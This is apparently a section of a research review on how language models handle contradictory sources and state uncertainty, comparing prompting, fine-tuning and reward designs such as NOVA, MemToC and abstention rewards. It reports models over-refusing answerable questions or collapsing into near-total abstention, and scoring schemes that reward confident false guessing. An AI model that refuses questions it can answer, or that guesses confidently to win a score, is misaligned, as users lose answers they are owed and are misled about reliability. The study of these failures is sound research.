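About half of the claims were contested under every prompt. The largest improvement in CS-C was 0.018, and Qwen3-32B scored worse with the detailed rules than with the plain prompt. The paper gives no margins of error, and differences this small between averages of 100 reports could be due to chance. Dividing CS-R by CS-C shows that, on average, at most about a third of the relevant documents contradicted a contested claim. The models therefore tended to write what most of the documents supported and leave out the minority view.

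This study measures something different from Nachshoni and colleagues' study, so its results don't necessarily contradict the large gains they found. Suppose a report says that page A recommends infinite scrolling and page B advises against it. When that sentence is split into separate claims, each claim has documents for and against it, so a report that describes the conflict well could get the worst possible CS-C, whereas "Infinite scrolling suits some sites but not others" would probably score 0. The paper suggests that the instruction to attribute information may have raised the scores for this reason. Its test is therefore good evidence that these prompts rarely produced claims that all the sources could support, but weak evidence about whether the reports disclosed the disagreement. The tasks also differ, since a direct question draws attention to the disputed point and a request for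 a general report does not.

### Does the instruction make the answer more accurate?

*ConflictScore* also tests accuracy, on TruthfulQA questions with two options and ten retrieved web pages each. An instruction to watch for contradictions and choose the most reliable answer raised the accuracy of four models by 0.3 to 1.9 points. A second method let the model answer, then showed it the conflicting evidence for its answer and had it answer again. This added another 0.8 to 2.2 points, though some of that may come from the second attempt, which the models didn't get with the instruction alone. The feedback occasionally did harm, as when one model correctly answered that chewing gum is not itself illegal in Singapore, then switched because several of the pages claimed that it is. With the instruction alone, the models could reply only "A" or "B", so they became more accurate without stating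 any uncertainty. The feedback prompt also asked for a one-sentence justification, and one model used it to explain that the answer to a question about the country's biggest university depends on the definition and the country.

A warning can have a larger effect when the false information is more damaging. Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, had three copies of the same open model discuss a question after some or all of them had read a false passage. A one-sentence warning that the passage might be unreliable raised accuracy by up to 18 points when the copies voted on the answer and by up to 28 when they decided by consensus. With voting, the warning did not significantly reduce accuracy when the passage was true. These are the largest gains across three models and three tasks, and the study used only passages that two other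 models had confirmed as misleading, so the average benefit in ordinary use is probably smaller.

Instructions to abstain carry a greater risk, because they can make a model reject correct sources along with incorrect ones. In the MemToC test, a prompt to abstain and flag conflicts cut one model's use of correct tool outputs from 88% to 24%.

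## Can fine-tuning teach a model to state uncertainty about conflict?

Instructions have to be in every prompt, and changing a few words can change their effect. Fine-tuning changes the model itself, so it could make a model report uncertainty without being asked. In supervised fine-tuning, researchers collect questions with the replies they want and adjust the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make those replies more probable. The model learns to imitate the replies, whether they contain a plain answer, a percentage or "I don't know". Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of replies to the same question, with one labelled as better. It raises the probability of the better reply relative to the worse one, while limiting how far the model moves from its original behaviour.

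### What should the target reply be?

The right fine-tuning target for a question can depend on what the model already knows. Suppose a document gives the answer B, but the researchers know that the correct answer is A. If they trained the model to reply "A", a model that already knew A would learn to rely on its knowledge, but one that had never learned A would learn to contradict documents without any basis. Training on "I don't know" would suit the second model, but it would teach the first to withhold an answer it knows.

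It is also hard to choose the right percentage for a training example, because whether a single answer is right or wrong doesn't show if the model should have been 60% or 80% confident. A conflict report such as "The document gives B, but I recall A" is accurate for any model that recalls A, but someone still has to decide how strongly it should favour one side. NOVA's training examples contain percentages, those in the MemToC experiments contain plain correct answers, and methods for teaching refusal use "I don't know".

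### How NOVA builds its examples

Liu and colleagues base NOVA on three rules. When passages contradict each other, the model should answer from stored knowledge, with the confidence it would have had without the passages. It should ignore irrelevant passages. When no passage helps, it should again answer from stored knowledge.

Each question comes from HotpotQA, requires several facts to answer, and is paired with three passages. A conflicting group contains the correct passage and at least one that gives a false answer. A consistent group combines the correct passage with unhelpful ones, and an irrelevant group has only unhelpful passages. The model judged whether each passage answers the question and whether the group points to one answer, then gave its own answer and a confidence percentage. A passage counts as "highly relevant" if it states an answer, even a wrong one.

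Four models each wrote 16 responses to each of about 6,000 prompts. No stronger model wrote or graded the responses. The table shows how many of Llama-3.1-8B's responses survived each filter.

| Filter | Responses left |
|---|---|
| None | 96,000 |
| Software can extract the answer, confidence and judgements | 78,200 |
| The judgements of the passages and the group are correct | 35,255 |
| The reasoning refers to the rules | 28,790 |
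| Only the response with the best Brier score for each question | 4,895 |
| The question has a surviving response from all four models | 2,801 |
| The three kinds of group are balanced | 1,945 |

More than half of the readable responses failed the check on judgements, so the model often misread its passages even when given definitions. The check on reasoning is weak because it tests for expressions such as "rules" and "Step 4", whose presence doesn't establish that the model answered from stored knowledge.

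Choosing responses by Brier score could leave some overconfidence in the training data. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 4 of 16 attempts, each time with 90% confidence, and wrongly in the other 12, each time with 80%. The right answers have a Brier penalty of 0.01 and the wrong ones 0.64, so the filter keeps a right answer with 90% confidence, although the model is right only a quarter of the time. The Brier score rewards honest probabilities when a model states them before the outcome is known, but selecting responses afterwards favours lucky ones.

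### What NOVA's training achieved

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned each model on its own 1,945 responses and tested it on four sets of questions with mixtures of correct, false and unhelpful passages. They compared this fine-tuning with a plain prompt, a prompt that contained the three rules, and "label-only" training, which used the same answers and percentages without the reasoning. The table gives average ECE.

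| Model | Plain prompt | Rules in the prompt | Label-only training | NOVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.411 | 0.314 | 0.353 | 0.266 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.366 | 0.323 | 0.315 | 0.264 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.407 | 0.373 | 0.440 | 0.311 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.437 | 0.388 | 0.517 | 0.344 |
| Average | 0.405 | 0.350 | 0.406 | 0.296 |

NOVA lowered ECE by 0.109 on average compared with the plain prompt. But the trained models also had the rules in their prompt, and the rules alone lowered ECE by 0.056, so fine-tuning accounts for about half of the gain. NOVA also raised AUROC in all four models, most in Llama-3.1-8B (from 0.605 to 0.751). The rules alone raised it only in Llama-3.1-8B and lowered it in the other three.

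Label-only training did not help on average, which suggests that the models need to reason about the passages before they give a percentage. It improved Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B but harmed the two DeepSeek models, which were built to reason before answering. Training on examples without reasoning may have weakened their ability to do this, so part of NOVA's advantage over label-only training may come from that harm rather than from NOVA's rules.

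The paper also reports an "out-of-domain" gain of 0.080, but that test used five passages instead of three on two of the same question sets. The "in-domain" average already includes three question sets that NOVA didn't train on, and neither figure covers a new field such as medicine or law. A more informative test used passages found by a real search component. Average ECE fell from 0.492 to 0.300 in that test, but NOVA's results still ranged from 0.193 in Llama-3.1-8B to 0.415 in the DeepSeek model based on Qwen.

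Some of the gain comes from better handling of missing evidence rather than conflict. Liu and colleagues replaced the original replies with NOVA's only where at least two passages stated an answer, which is where the rule about contradictions applies. This lowered ECE by 0.075 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.041 in Qwen2.5-7B. Replacing replies only where no passage stated an answer lowered it by 0.064 in Llama and 0.062 in Qwen. In Qwen, better handling of missing evidence therefore mattered more than better handling of conflict.

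### When the stored answer is wrong

A model that falls back on stored knowledge can discard a correct answer in its context. Before NOVA's training, Llama-3.1-8B answered the question about the *Simpsons* planet with a false passage's answer and 80% confidence. After the training, it listed the planets from all three passages, concluded that it couldn't rely on them and answered "Xenon Prime" with 10% confidence. None of the passages mentioned Xenon Prime, and one gave the correct answer, Rigel VII.

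The low confidence is an improvement, and a reader who sees the reasoning gets something close to a conflict report, but the answer itself is useless. Choosing one of the three passages at random would have been right a third of the time, so falling back on stored knowledge helps accuracy only if that knowledge is right more often. The Brier score still favors the wrong answer. "Xenon Prime" at 10% receives a penalty of only 0.01, while the correct "Rigel VII" at 33% would have received 0.45. A model can score well on calibration by giving bad answers with little confidence, so calibration has to be read together with accuracy. NOVA raised accuracy by 1.2 to 1.7 points in three models but lowered it by about 5 points in Llama-3.1-8B, the model whose calibration improved most.

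Liu and colleagues defend the rule as a cautious way to calibrate confidence, not as the best way to find the truth. They concede that the model's stored knowledge may be out of date. But outdated knowledge also harms calibration if the model assigns high confidence to the old answer.

The rules fail differently when only one passage states an answer and that passage is false. Following them, the model treats the other passages as noise and answers from the false one. It can't detect the error unless it also compares the passage with its stored knowledge. None of the training groups contains only false passages, although calibration was worst in that situation. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B had an ECE of 0.777 when every passage was false.

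### Teaching a model to say "I don't know"

Refusal training teaches a model to abstain from answering some questions. In R-Tuning, which Zhang, Diao and colleagues introduced in 2024, researchers first find the questions that the model gets wrong, then fine-tune it to express uncertainty or refuse on those questions and to answer the others. The target response depends on what the model knows, not on any documents. US-Tuning, proposed by Li, Tang and Yang in *Know the Unknown* (2024), addresses questions whose context lacks the answer. It first trains the model to recognise such gaps, which weakens its ability to answer questions, then trains it on further instructions to restore that ability.

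Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, studied what refusal training does to models that read retrieved documents. They used Llama models for English questions and Qwen models for Chinese ones, mostly with about 7 billion parameters. To find out what a model knew, they had it answer each question repeatedly without documents. Questions that it usually got right were ones it should answer, and the rest were ones it should refuse. Over-refusal is then

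$$\text{over-refusal rate}=\frac{\text{refusals on questions it should answer}}{\text{all questions it should answer}}$$

The proper refusal rate is the fraction of questions a model refuses among those it should refuse. A model that refuses everything scores 100%, but it also refuses every question it should answer, so this rate alone is little evidence that a model refuses the right questions.

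When all the retrieved documents were irrelevant, the models refused many questions they could have answered, even without refusal training. R-Tuning made this over-refusal worse, but in-context fine-tuning reduced it. In-context fine-tuning includes helpful or unhelpful documents in each training prompt and trains the model to answer or refuse based on both its knowledge and the documents.

A plausible explanation is that R-Tuning teaches a model to refuse based on the question, while a model with documents must also consider the evidence. If a model has learned to refuse questions about obscure singers, it may still refuse when a page names the singer. In-context fine-tuning gives it practice in recognizing when a document supplies the answer. But Zhou and colleagues also found that better refusals didn't necessarily improve calibration or accuracy.

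The unhelpful documents in this study lacked the answer but were not written to give a false one, so the results concern missing evidence more than conflict. The scheme's cases depend on whether the model can answer correctly without the documents and whether the documents contain the answer. There is no separate case for a document that gives a wrong answer. A model trained to answer whenever a document contains an answer might even become easier to mislead.

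### Training on the correct answer

Another approach is to train the model to decide whether its own answer or the context's is right. *To Trust or Not to Trust?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) calls a model situatedly faithful if it relies on the context only as much as is warranted, given the model's own knowledge. In the paper's method, CR-DPO (confidence reasoning DPO), the model compares the two answers in writing, and training favours reasoning that ends in the correct answer over reasoning that ends in a wrong one. This improved Llama-3-8B's accuracy, including on datasets it wasn't trained on. Because the training target is still a choice of answer, the method doesn't directly teach a model to tell the user how doubtful that choice is.

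MemToC (August 2026) is the most careful test of this kind of training. Varlamov and colleagues built it from 542 factual questions, each with a working call to a software tool. The tool returns the correct answer, a plausible false answer, an error message, or nothing. These four conditions, each with three wordings of the instructions, give 6,504 test prompts. The researchers also asked each model for its best guess without the tool, so they knew whether the model's own answer and the tool's result were each right.

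One question was who played Colonel Potter in the television series *M\*A\*S\*H*. Without the tool, a model correctly answered "Harry Morgan". When the tool returned "McLean Stevenson", who played a different commanding officer in the series, the model gave that name instead.

This was typical of the four instruction-tuned models, which rarely kept a right answer when the tool returned a false result. When their stored answer was also wrong, they repeated the tool's believable but false result 78.4% to 86.0% of the time, almost as often as they followed a correct one. But they abstained in 73.9% to 99.5% of cases when the tool returned an explicit error message. A larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, kept its right answer slightly more often than the smaller ones (in 21% of cases) but abstained after only 44% of errors, though this was a single run with a compressed version of the model.

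Two annotators labelled 120 replies to false tool results, 24 from each of five models, including one without instruction tuning. Neither found a reply that acknowledged the conflict, and the 95% confidence interval for the true share is 0% to 3%. They counted only replies that referred to the model's own knowledge, so a complaint that the tool's output looked irrelevant wouldn't have counted. In an earlier version of the test, 11 of 118 replies acknowledged the conflict, but that version used different questions and criteria.

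### Three sentences added to the prompt

Before training, Varlamov and colleagues tried adding one or two sentences to the prompt. The first version warned that tool outputs may be wrong or out of date. The second told the model to trust its own knowledge if it was confident, and otherwise to follow the tool. The third told it to state any discrepancy and to answer "UNKNOWN" if it couldn't tell which side was right. In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of correct stored answers that the model kept when the tool returned a false result. The second is the percentage of correct tool results that the model followed when its stored answer was wrong.

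| Model | Nothing added | Warning | Trust confident knowledge | Flag or abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.3 / 87.8 | 21.0 / 75.1 | 50.6 / 79.4 | 12.3 / 23.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.8 / 80.2 | 17.7 / 80.2 | 25.0 / 82.6 | 21.0 / 58.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.9 / 82.6 | 40.3 / 70.0 | 37.3 / 75.1 | 1.5 / 25.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 10.2 / 88.2 | 8.7 / 88.2 | 18.9 / 85.8 | 43.3 / 35.3 |

These figures are for one wording of the surrounding prompt. Across all three wordings, the added sentences made models keep more correct answers in 11 of 12 combinations, but only three of those gains held for each wording.

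The instruction to flag or abstain comes closest to asking for a conflict report, and it made Llama-3.1-8B withhold correct and false results almost equally. The model followed correct results 27% as often as before, and it repeated false results 26% as often when its stored answer was also wrong. Since it didn't know the answer to any of these questions, it had little basis for telling a correct result from a false one. Abstaining may be sensible when mistakes could do serious harm, but it doesn't show that the model can judge whether the tool is right. Gemma 2 9B did somewhat better, following correct results 73% as often as before and repeating false ones 53% as often.

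### Four models, two kinds of training

The training data had two examples for each question. In one, the tool returned a false answer and the target was the correct answer. In the other, the tool returned the correct answer and the target repeated it. A model can't satisfy both examples by always following the tool or always ignoring it. Supervised fine-tuning used only these targets, while DPO also marked the false answer as the worse reply.

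The training target is the correct answer whether or not the model knows it. Llama-3.1-8B got 378 of 540 questions wrong from memory under the standard wording, so in about 70% of the examples with a false tool result, the target was probably an answer it couldn't have worked out. By MemToC's own standard, a model should point out the conflict and abstain when the tool and its stored answer are both wrong, but no training example showed this. The training therefore encouraged models to give definite answers when they should have expressed doubt.

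Varlamov and colleagues counted a method as successful if the model kept significantly more right answers without a detected loss in following correct tool results. They trained on half the questions and tested on the other half, then swapped the halves. The changes are in percentage points.

| Model | Supervised: right answers kept | Supervised: correct results followed | DPO: right answers kept | DPO: correct results followed |
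|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +14.3 | no significant change | +5.8 | no significant change |
| Gemma 2 9B | +17.0 | +5.6 | +9.3 | no significant change |
| Qwen2.5-7B | no improvement | +5.9 | no significant change | no significant change |
| Mistral-7B | +41.8 | −27.6 | +6.0 | −4.5 |

Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma 2 9B passed with both kinds of training, while Mistral and Qwen failed with both, so the model mattered more than the training method. Gemma with supervised fine-tuning gave the most convincing result, because it kept more of its own right answers and also accepted more correct tool results. It was also the only combination to pass under each of the three wordings separately. Mistral's large gain came mostly from using the tool less overall. Qwen followed the tool more often, whether the tool was right or wrong.

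Even where fine-tuning helped, the gains were modest. After supervised fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B still gave up its correct answer in about two-thirds of conflicts, and Gemma 2 9B in almost three-quarters. Adding the sentence about trusting confident knowledge to Gemma's prompt had a similar effect to fine-tuning it, and this gain was one of the three that held for every wording. But the prompt reduced Gemma's abstentions after tool errors more than fine-tuning did.

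The gains also depended on how the test was built. In an earlier version, DPO improved Llama-3.1-8B by 24 points. The gain fell to 5.8 points after Varlamov and colleagues rebuilt the questions and kept related ones from appearing in both the training and test halves. Training with two other random seeds gave gains of 7.7 and 8.6 points, so the smaller effect is at least repeatable.

Some of the improvement from fine-tuning carried over to other datasets. On questions built from FaithEval and ARC, a set of science questions, DPO raised the share of right answers that Gemma kept from 66.9% to 78.1% when the false information appeared as a bare value. When it appeared in a passage, the share rose only from 31.4% to 36.1%. When the models were trained on those questions and tested on MemToC, Gemma improved by 4.6 points and Llama did not change significantly.

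### Fewer abstentions after training

Across the prompts and training methods, the model abstained less often after tool errors or on questions it couldn't answer in 19 of the 20 combinations of method and model. The exception was DPO on Llama-3.1-8B. The drops ranged from about one point for DPO on Gemma 2 9B to 57.7 points for supervised fine-tuning on Mistral-7B. The count of 19 is based on averages over prompt wordings. In the single wording shown in the table of prompts, the instruction to flag or abstain didn't reduce abstention after errors in Llama or Qwen.

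Fewer abstentions after a tool error can be an improvement, because a model that has stored the answer doesn't need the tool. When the tool returned a permission error instead of a service-unavailable error, Llama-3.1-8B abstained less and gave its correct stored answer in 35% of the relevant cases, up from 9%. But the models also abstained less on FaithEval's unanswerable questions. The share of abstentions fell from 28.2% to 20.6% in Gemma after DPO and from 17.4% to 10.6% in Llama after supervised fine-tuning. A model that resists false sources better may therefore also be more likely to invent an answer.

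### Hedges that match the model's own answers

In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025), Eikema, Ilia and colleagues present Faithful Uncertainty Tuning. They sample several answers to the same question from a model and measure how well the answers agree. They then add hedges such as "possibly" or "likely" to match that agreement and fine-tune the model on the results, so its wording reflects how much its own answers vary. The method doesn't require knowing which answer is right.

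This method should fail when a false document makes the model's answers consistent. Suppose a model names Harry Morgan in 12 of 20 attempts without a tool, but names McLean Stevenson in 19 of 20 after a tool returns a false result. A reply whose confidence matched that agreement would give the wrong name with hardly any hedge. This is an inference from how the method works, not a measured result.

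How well agreement between a model's answers measures its confidence depends heavily on the context. Zhou and colleagues took a model's confidence to be the share of its 16 answers that agreed. On an English test, the Brier score was 0.127 without documents. It improved to 0.026 with one helpful document among ten, but worsened to 0.192 when all ten were unhelpful. Liu and colleagues also measured confidence by answer frequency, using the mixtures of passages on which they tested NOVA. Before any fine-tuning, the ECE was 0.342 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.414 for Qwen2.5-7B, worse than for the percentages those models wrote after NOVA's training. For the two DeepSeek models, it was 0.190 and 0.170, much better than the 0.311 and 0.344 for the percentages they wrote after that training. For those two models, agreement between answers might have been a better training target than the percentages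 NOVA selected, at least when the context contains some correct passages.

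## Which rewards teach a model to admit uncertainty?

Reinforcement learning requires only a way to score what the model writes, whereas fine-tuning on example replies requires someone to decide in advance what it should write. The model answers the same question several times, a program scores each reply, and training makes high-scoring replies more probable. Usually, the program checks only the final answer and gives 1 point if it is right and 0 for anything else.

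This reward does not penalize wrong guesses. An answer with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average, while "I don't know" earns 0, so guessing is better than abstaining whenever $p>0$. Reporting a conflict also earns 0 from a program that accepts only a single answer. If two equally reliable sources give A and B, picking one earns half a point on average, but "one source gives A and the other gives B" earns nothing.

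### The same incentive in tests

Kalai and colleagues prove this more generally in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. If a grader gives only 1 or 0, and always gives 0 for abstaining, then abstaining is never a model's best reply, whatever the model believes about the correct answer. The proof makes no assumption about how the model works, so it also covers RAG, where a guess can still have a higher expected score than abstaining when a search finds nothing convincing.

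Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. On the other 40, Model A abstains, while Model B guesses and gets 10 right. With one point per correct answer, B wins 70 to 60, despite making 30 false statements. If a point were deducted for each wrong answer, A would win 60 to 40. Kalai and colleagues conclude that adding a few tests for false statements can't change much while the main tests reward guessing, so they want to change how the main tests are scored.

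They propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in each question, because otherwise no single model can be best for every penalty unless it is always right. When the penalty is stated, one model can be best for all of them by answering only when its confidence is above the threshold that the penalty sets. They call this behavioural calibration. Testers could check for it by repeating the questions with different thresholds, without asking the model to give its confidence as a percentage.

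*Why Language Models Hallucinate* makes an argument about what would maximise a score. Santosh Vempala, a co-author, called the work "entirely theoretical" in a talk, and it doesn't show how much of the overconfidence in real models comes from scoring. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence in *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*. They trained models on mathematics problems with rewards for correct answers, then tested them on AbstentionBench, a collection of tests that includes many unanswerable questions. Training lowered the F1 score for abstaining by 1.2 to 2.6 points in three Qwen3 models of 4 to 14 billion parameters and by 14.9 points in Llama-3.2-3B. These declines fit the theory, but three of the four were small.

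### Penalise errors or score the confidence?

One remedy is a three-valued reward with the same scoring as before, 1 for a right answer, $-L$ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. It is simple, but it fixes the answering threshold during training unless the prompt states that threshold. The user also can't tell whether a plain answer has a 76% or a 99% chance of being right.

The other remedy has the model state a confidence $c$ with every answer and scores both together:

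$$r=y-(c-y)^2$$

Here $y$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second term is the Brier penalty. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the average reward is

$$p\left[1-(1-c)^2\right]-(1-p)c^2=2pc-c^2=p^2-(c-p)^2$$

The last term is zero only when $c=p$, so a truthful confidence gets the highest average score, $p^2$. Since $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model also does best by giving its most likely answer. In the earlier example, where conflicting sources gave B a probability of 0.72 and A 0.28, "B, 72%" scores 0.52 on average, "B, 100%" scores 0.44 and "A, 28%" scores 0.08. The table compares the best reply under each reward, with its average score in brackets.

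| Chance that the best answer is right | 1 for right, 0 otherwise | Three-valued, $L=3$ | Scored confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | Answer (0.20) | Abstain (0) | Answer, "20%" (0.04) |
| 0.72 | Answer (0.72) | Abstain (0) | Answer, "72%" (0.52) |
| 0.90 | Answer (0.90) | Answer (0.60) | Answer, "90%" (0.81) |

The first term, $y$, is essential because with the Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0% confidence in it. Including $y$ also reverses the ranking in the *Simpsons* example, where the wrong "Xenon Prime" at 10% now scores −0.01 and the correct "Rigel VII" at 33% scores 0.55.

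In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani and colleagues (2025) trained models with a reward for correctness plus a Brier score. As Li and colleagues describe the method, the model answers, reflects on its answer and then gives a confidence estimate. A program can use a low estimate to abstain or search again, so Li and colleagues are too harsh when they object that a low-confidence answer takes extra time and text but ends in a warning the user can't act on. But the estimate alone doesn't tell the user that two sources disagree, so a model trained with this reward can express honest doubt without reporting the conflict.

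The reward also gives little incentive to improve on hard questions. Raising $p$ from 0.05 to 0.10 increases the best average reward, $p^2$, by only 0.0075. In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) therefore recommend giving correctness more weight than the Brier penalty. If a right answer counts double, the best average reward becomes $p+p^2$, and the same improvement raises it by 0.0575.

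### A search agent that can give up

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, trained agents based on Qwen2.5-7B that search Wikipedia several times before answering. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one 0, and an abstention a reward in between. If abstaining earns a fixed $r$, answering has a higher expected reward only when the probability $p$ of being right exceeds $r$, so $r=0.5$ sets the same threshold as a penalty of $L=1$.

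In their own method, the reward for abstaining depends on the question. They first let a model that never abstains try each question, and take its success rate as $p$, with a minimum of 0.05. Abstaining then earns

$$1-p^{\gamma}$$

where $\gamma$, the "courage" factor, lies between 0 and 1. A smaller $\gamma$ makes abstaining less attractive. The program also adjusts this reward throughout training. If the agent abstains more often than the estimates imply, the reward falls, to as low as −1, and if it abstains less often, the reward rises, to at most 1.

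Before that adjustment, $\gamma=1$ makes answering worthwhile when $p$ exceeds 0.5. The value that worked best, $\gamma=0.2$, lowers the threshold to about 0.25. If the model gets a question right 5% of the time, abstaining earns 0.45 and answering earns 0.05 on average. If it gets the question right 30% of the time, abstaining earns 0.21 and answering earns 0.30.

Zhang and colleagues trained agents on 5,000 questions. Some agents started directly from Qwen2.5-7B, while others first learned from 5,000 examples of a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, searching and reasoning. The table gives averages over three sets of questions that each require several facts (HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue).

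| Start and reward for abstaining | Right answers | Abstentions | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, 0 | 49.3% | 1.7% | 50.0% |
| Direct, fixed at 0.05 | 0% | 99.9% | 0% |
| Direct, by question ($\gamma=0.2$) | 45.9% | 24.6% | 59.1% |
| After examples, 0 | 55.2% | 1.2% | 55.9% |
| After examples, fixed at 0.2 | 48.8% | 23.9% | 64.9% |
| After examples, fixed at 0.4 | 46.9% | 33.8% | 70.8% |
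| After examples, by question ($\gamma=0.2$) | 52.9% | 19.2% | 66.2% |
| After examples, by question ($\gamma=0.5$) | 48.4% | 30.6% | 69.9% |

After the examples, the reward with $\gamma=0.2$ reduced wrong answers from about 44% of questions to 28%, while right answers fell by only 2.3 points. That trade is worthwhile for any penalty $L$ above about 0.15. This reward also beat a fixed reward of 0.2 on both right answers and selective accuracy. The advantage mostly disappeared at higher rates of abstention, as the rows for a fixed 0.4 and $\gamma=0.5$ show.

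Changing the training questions instead of the reward gave erratic results. When unanswerable questions made up 30% of the training set, the agent that started training without examples abstained on 52.2% of test questions, while the agent that had first seen examples abstained on 1.8%. Zhang and colleagues warn that their method may lead agents to abstain more on topics where models have limited knowledge, such as minority cultures, because the reward depends on the model's past success.

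These experiments test how the agent handles missing evidence. It had to notice that its searches had not produced an answer, and no contradictory pages were planted.

### How training can end in near-total abstention

The agent that abstained on 99.9% of questions is puzzling, because a reward of 0.05 for abstaining should make it attractive only when the chance of being right is below 5%. Che and colleagues offer a possible explanation by proving that training in small steps can lead a model to abstain even on questions it can answer. They still agree with Kalai and colleagues that penalizing errors gives an ideal decision-maker the right incentive.

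Suppose the model answers a question with probability $a$ and otherwise abstains. Training adjusts an internal number $v$, where $a=1/(1+e^{-v})$. Reinforcement learning usually also includes an anchor, a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The combined push on $v$ is

$$a(1-a)\left[(1+L)p-L-\beta(v-v_0)\right]$$

where $v_0$ is the original value and $\beta$ the strength of the anchor. The terms before the anchor are the average gain from answering. Both this gain and the anchor's pull are multiplied by $a(1-a)$, which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time but about 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand attempts. If training pushes the model to near-total abstention, the reward that should bring it back and the anchor that should have held it in place fade together.

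Hard questions can teach a model to stop answering easy ones. In one of Che and colleagues' simulations, the model gets half of the questions right 90% of the time and the other half 20% of the time. With a penalty of $L=4.5$ for a wrong answer, answering an easy question gains 0.45 points on average, but answering a hard one loses 3.4. An ideal model would answer only the easy questions, but a model that can't yet distinguish them well learns to answer less often in general. Its average reward then rises from below zero towards zero, so the training curve improves while coverage collapses.

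The proof requires three conditions:

- Answering every question loses points on average. In the simulation this is no longer true at $L=1$, and the collapse doesn't happen.
- The decision to answer depends on internal values that the questions share, within a limited range. If each question had its own adjustable value, easy questions would be unaffected by hard ones.
- The model chooses between answering and abstaining during training.

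Common group-normalised training methods such as GRPO can also cancel the intended effect of a larger penalty. They score each reply to a question by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the standard deviation. If 15 of 16 replies abstain and one is wrong, the wrong one gets a normalised score of −3.87 whether its penalty was 1 or 9. A single right answer in its place would get +3.87. When answers are this rare, the method therefore trains the model to answer whenever it is more than 50% confident, even if $L=9$ was meant to set the threshold at 90%.

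Che and colleagues tested the collapse on trivia questions without documents. They required Qwen2.5-1.5B to begin each reply by choosing to answer or refuse. On 500 questions that it could answer well, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps, in all three runs. When they made it answer anyway, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. When they repeated the training without the rewards from the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000, which is strong evidence that the hard questions caused the collapse. In a single run, Qwen2.5-7B also collapsed within ten steps, but it began answering again after more than 6,000 steps.

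They fix this by removing abstention from training. The model must answer every question and give a confidence, and training scores both, with correctness counting double. The system abstains only after training, when confidence is below a cutoff. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, coverage rose from 47% to about 80%, accuracy rose from 43% to 69% and the Brier score fell from 0.27 to 0.22. The 7-billion-parameter model reached 98% coverage, 94% accuracy and a Brier score of 0.05. But a small added component read the confidence from the model's internal state, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can learn to write equally good percentages. Kumaran's finding that written confidence follows commitment more than correctness gives some reason to doubt that it can.

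Other researchers have reported good results with three-valued rewards. Che and colleagues discuss two such methods, TruthRL and TIAR, and see no contradiction. Both methods use $L=1$, which group normalisation leaves unchanged, and their training questions may be easy enough that answering everything doesn't lose points. The second explanation is a conjecture. Che and colleagues, by contrast, chose their own mixtures of questions so that answering everything would lose points.

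The search agents also suggest that the collapse is not inevitable. After learning from examples, and before any reinforcement learning, the agent answered 53% of test questions correctly. If the training questions were about as hard, a fixed reward of 0.6 or 0.8 for abstaining should have made answering every question less rewarding than abstaining on every question. Yet these agents abstained on only 42% and 44% of questions. They decided whether to abstain after searching and expressed that decision in their own words, a case that Che and colleagues did not test. Seeing the search results may make it easier for an agent to separate questions it can answer from those it can't.

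### Rewards for handling conflict itself

None of these experiments put contradictory sources in the context. Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026) did, in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, using a reward model, which is a language model trained to score another model's replies. The reward model reads the question, the retrieved documents and the answer with its citations, then applies up to six checks in order. The first failed check determines the score.

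An audit of 256 answers from Yuanbao, a search assistant made by the Chinese company Tencent, shows why such checks are needed. All the answers had passed a check for correctness, so a reward for right answers would have given them all full marks. But a third cited several pages that went back to the same original source, and 12.5% ignored a conflict in the documents.

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B as the reward model, first on judgements by a larger model and then with reinforcement learning. On 1,160 test cases, many with rewritten answers or added documents, its share of exactly correct scores rose from 38.3% to 83.9%. They then used the reward model to train Qwen3-8B to write better answers from fixed sets of documents. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged Qwen3-8B's answers to 512 questions from before and after this training.

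| Result | Answers before | Answers after |
|---|---|---|
| Fails 1: no relevant citation for a main claim | 186 | 20 |
| Fails 2: fewer than two supporting sources | 42 | 4 |
| Fails 3: the sources aren't independent | 123 | 172 |
| Fails 4: misses a conflict | 63 | 110 |
| Fails 5: doesn't attribute the disagreement, or misstates an agreement | 53 | 123 |
| Fails 6: weighs the conflicting sources badly | 20 | 33 |
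| Passes all | 25 | 50 |

The average score on this seven-point scale rose from 2.83 to 4.19, but most of the gain came from the first two checks. Among answers that reached the fourth check, the share that missed a conflict fell only from 39% to 35%. At the fifth, the share that failed rose from 54% to 60%. More answers reached these checks after training, so the groups aren't strictly comparable. Still, the figures are better evidence that the model learned to cite several sources than that it learned to report conflicts.

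This reward also doesn't measure whether the answer is true, so a false answer with good citations can get the full reward. And if all the support for a claim comes from one original source, an honest answer can't pass the third check, which gives the model a reason to present copies as independent. Zhao and colleagues recognise the second risk. Their reward would be safer if combined with a reward for correctness.

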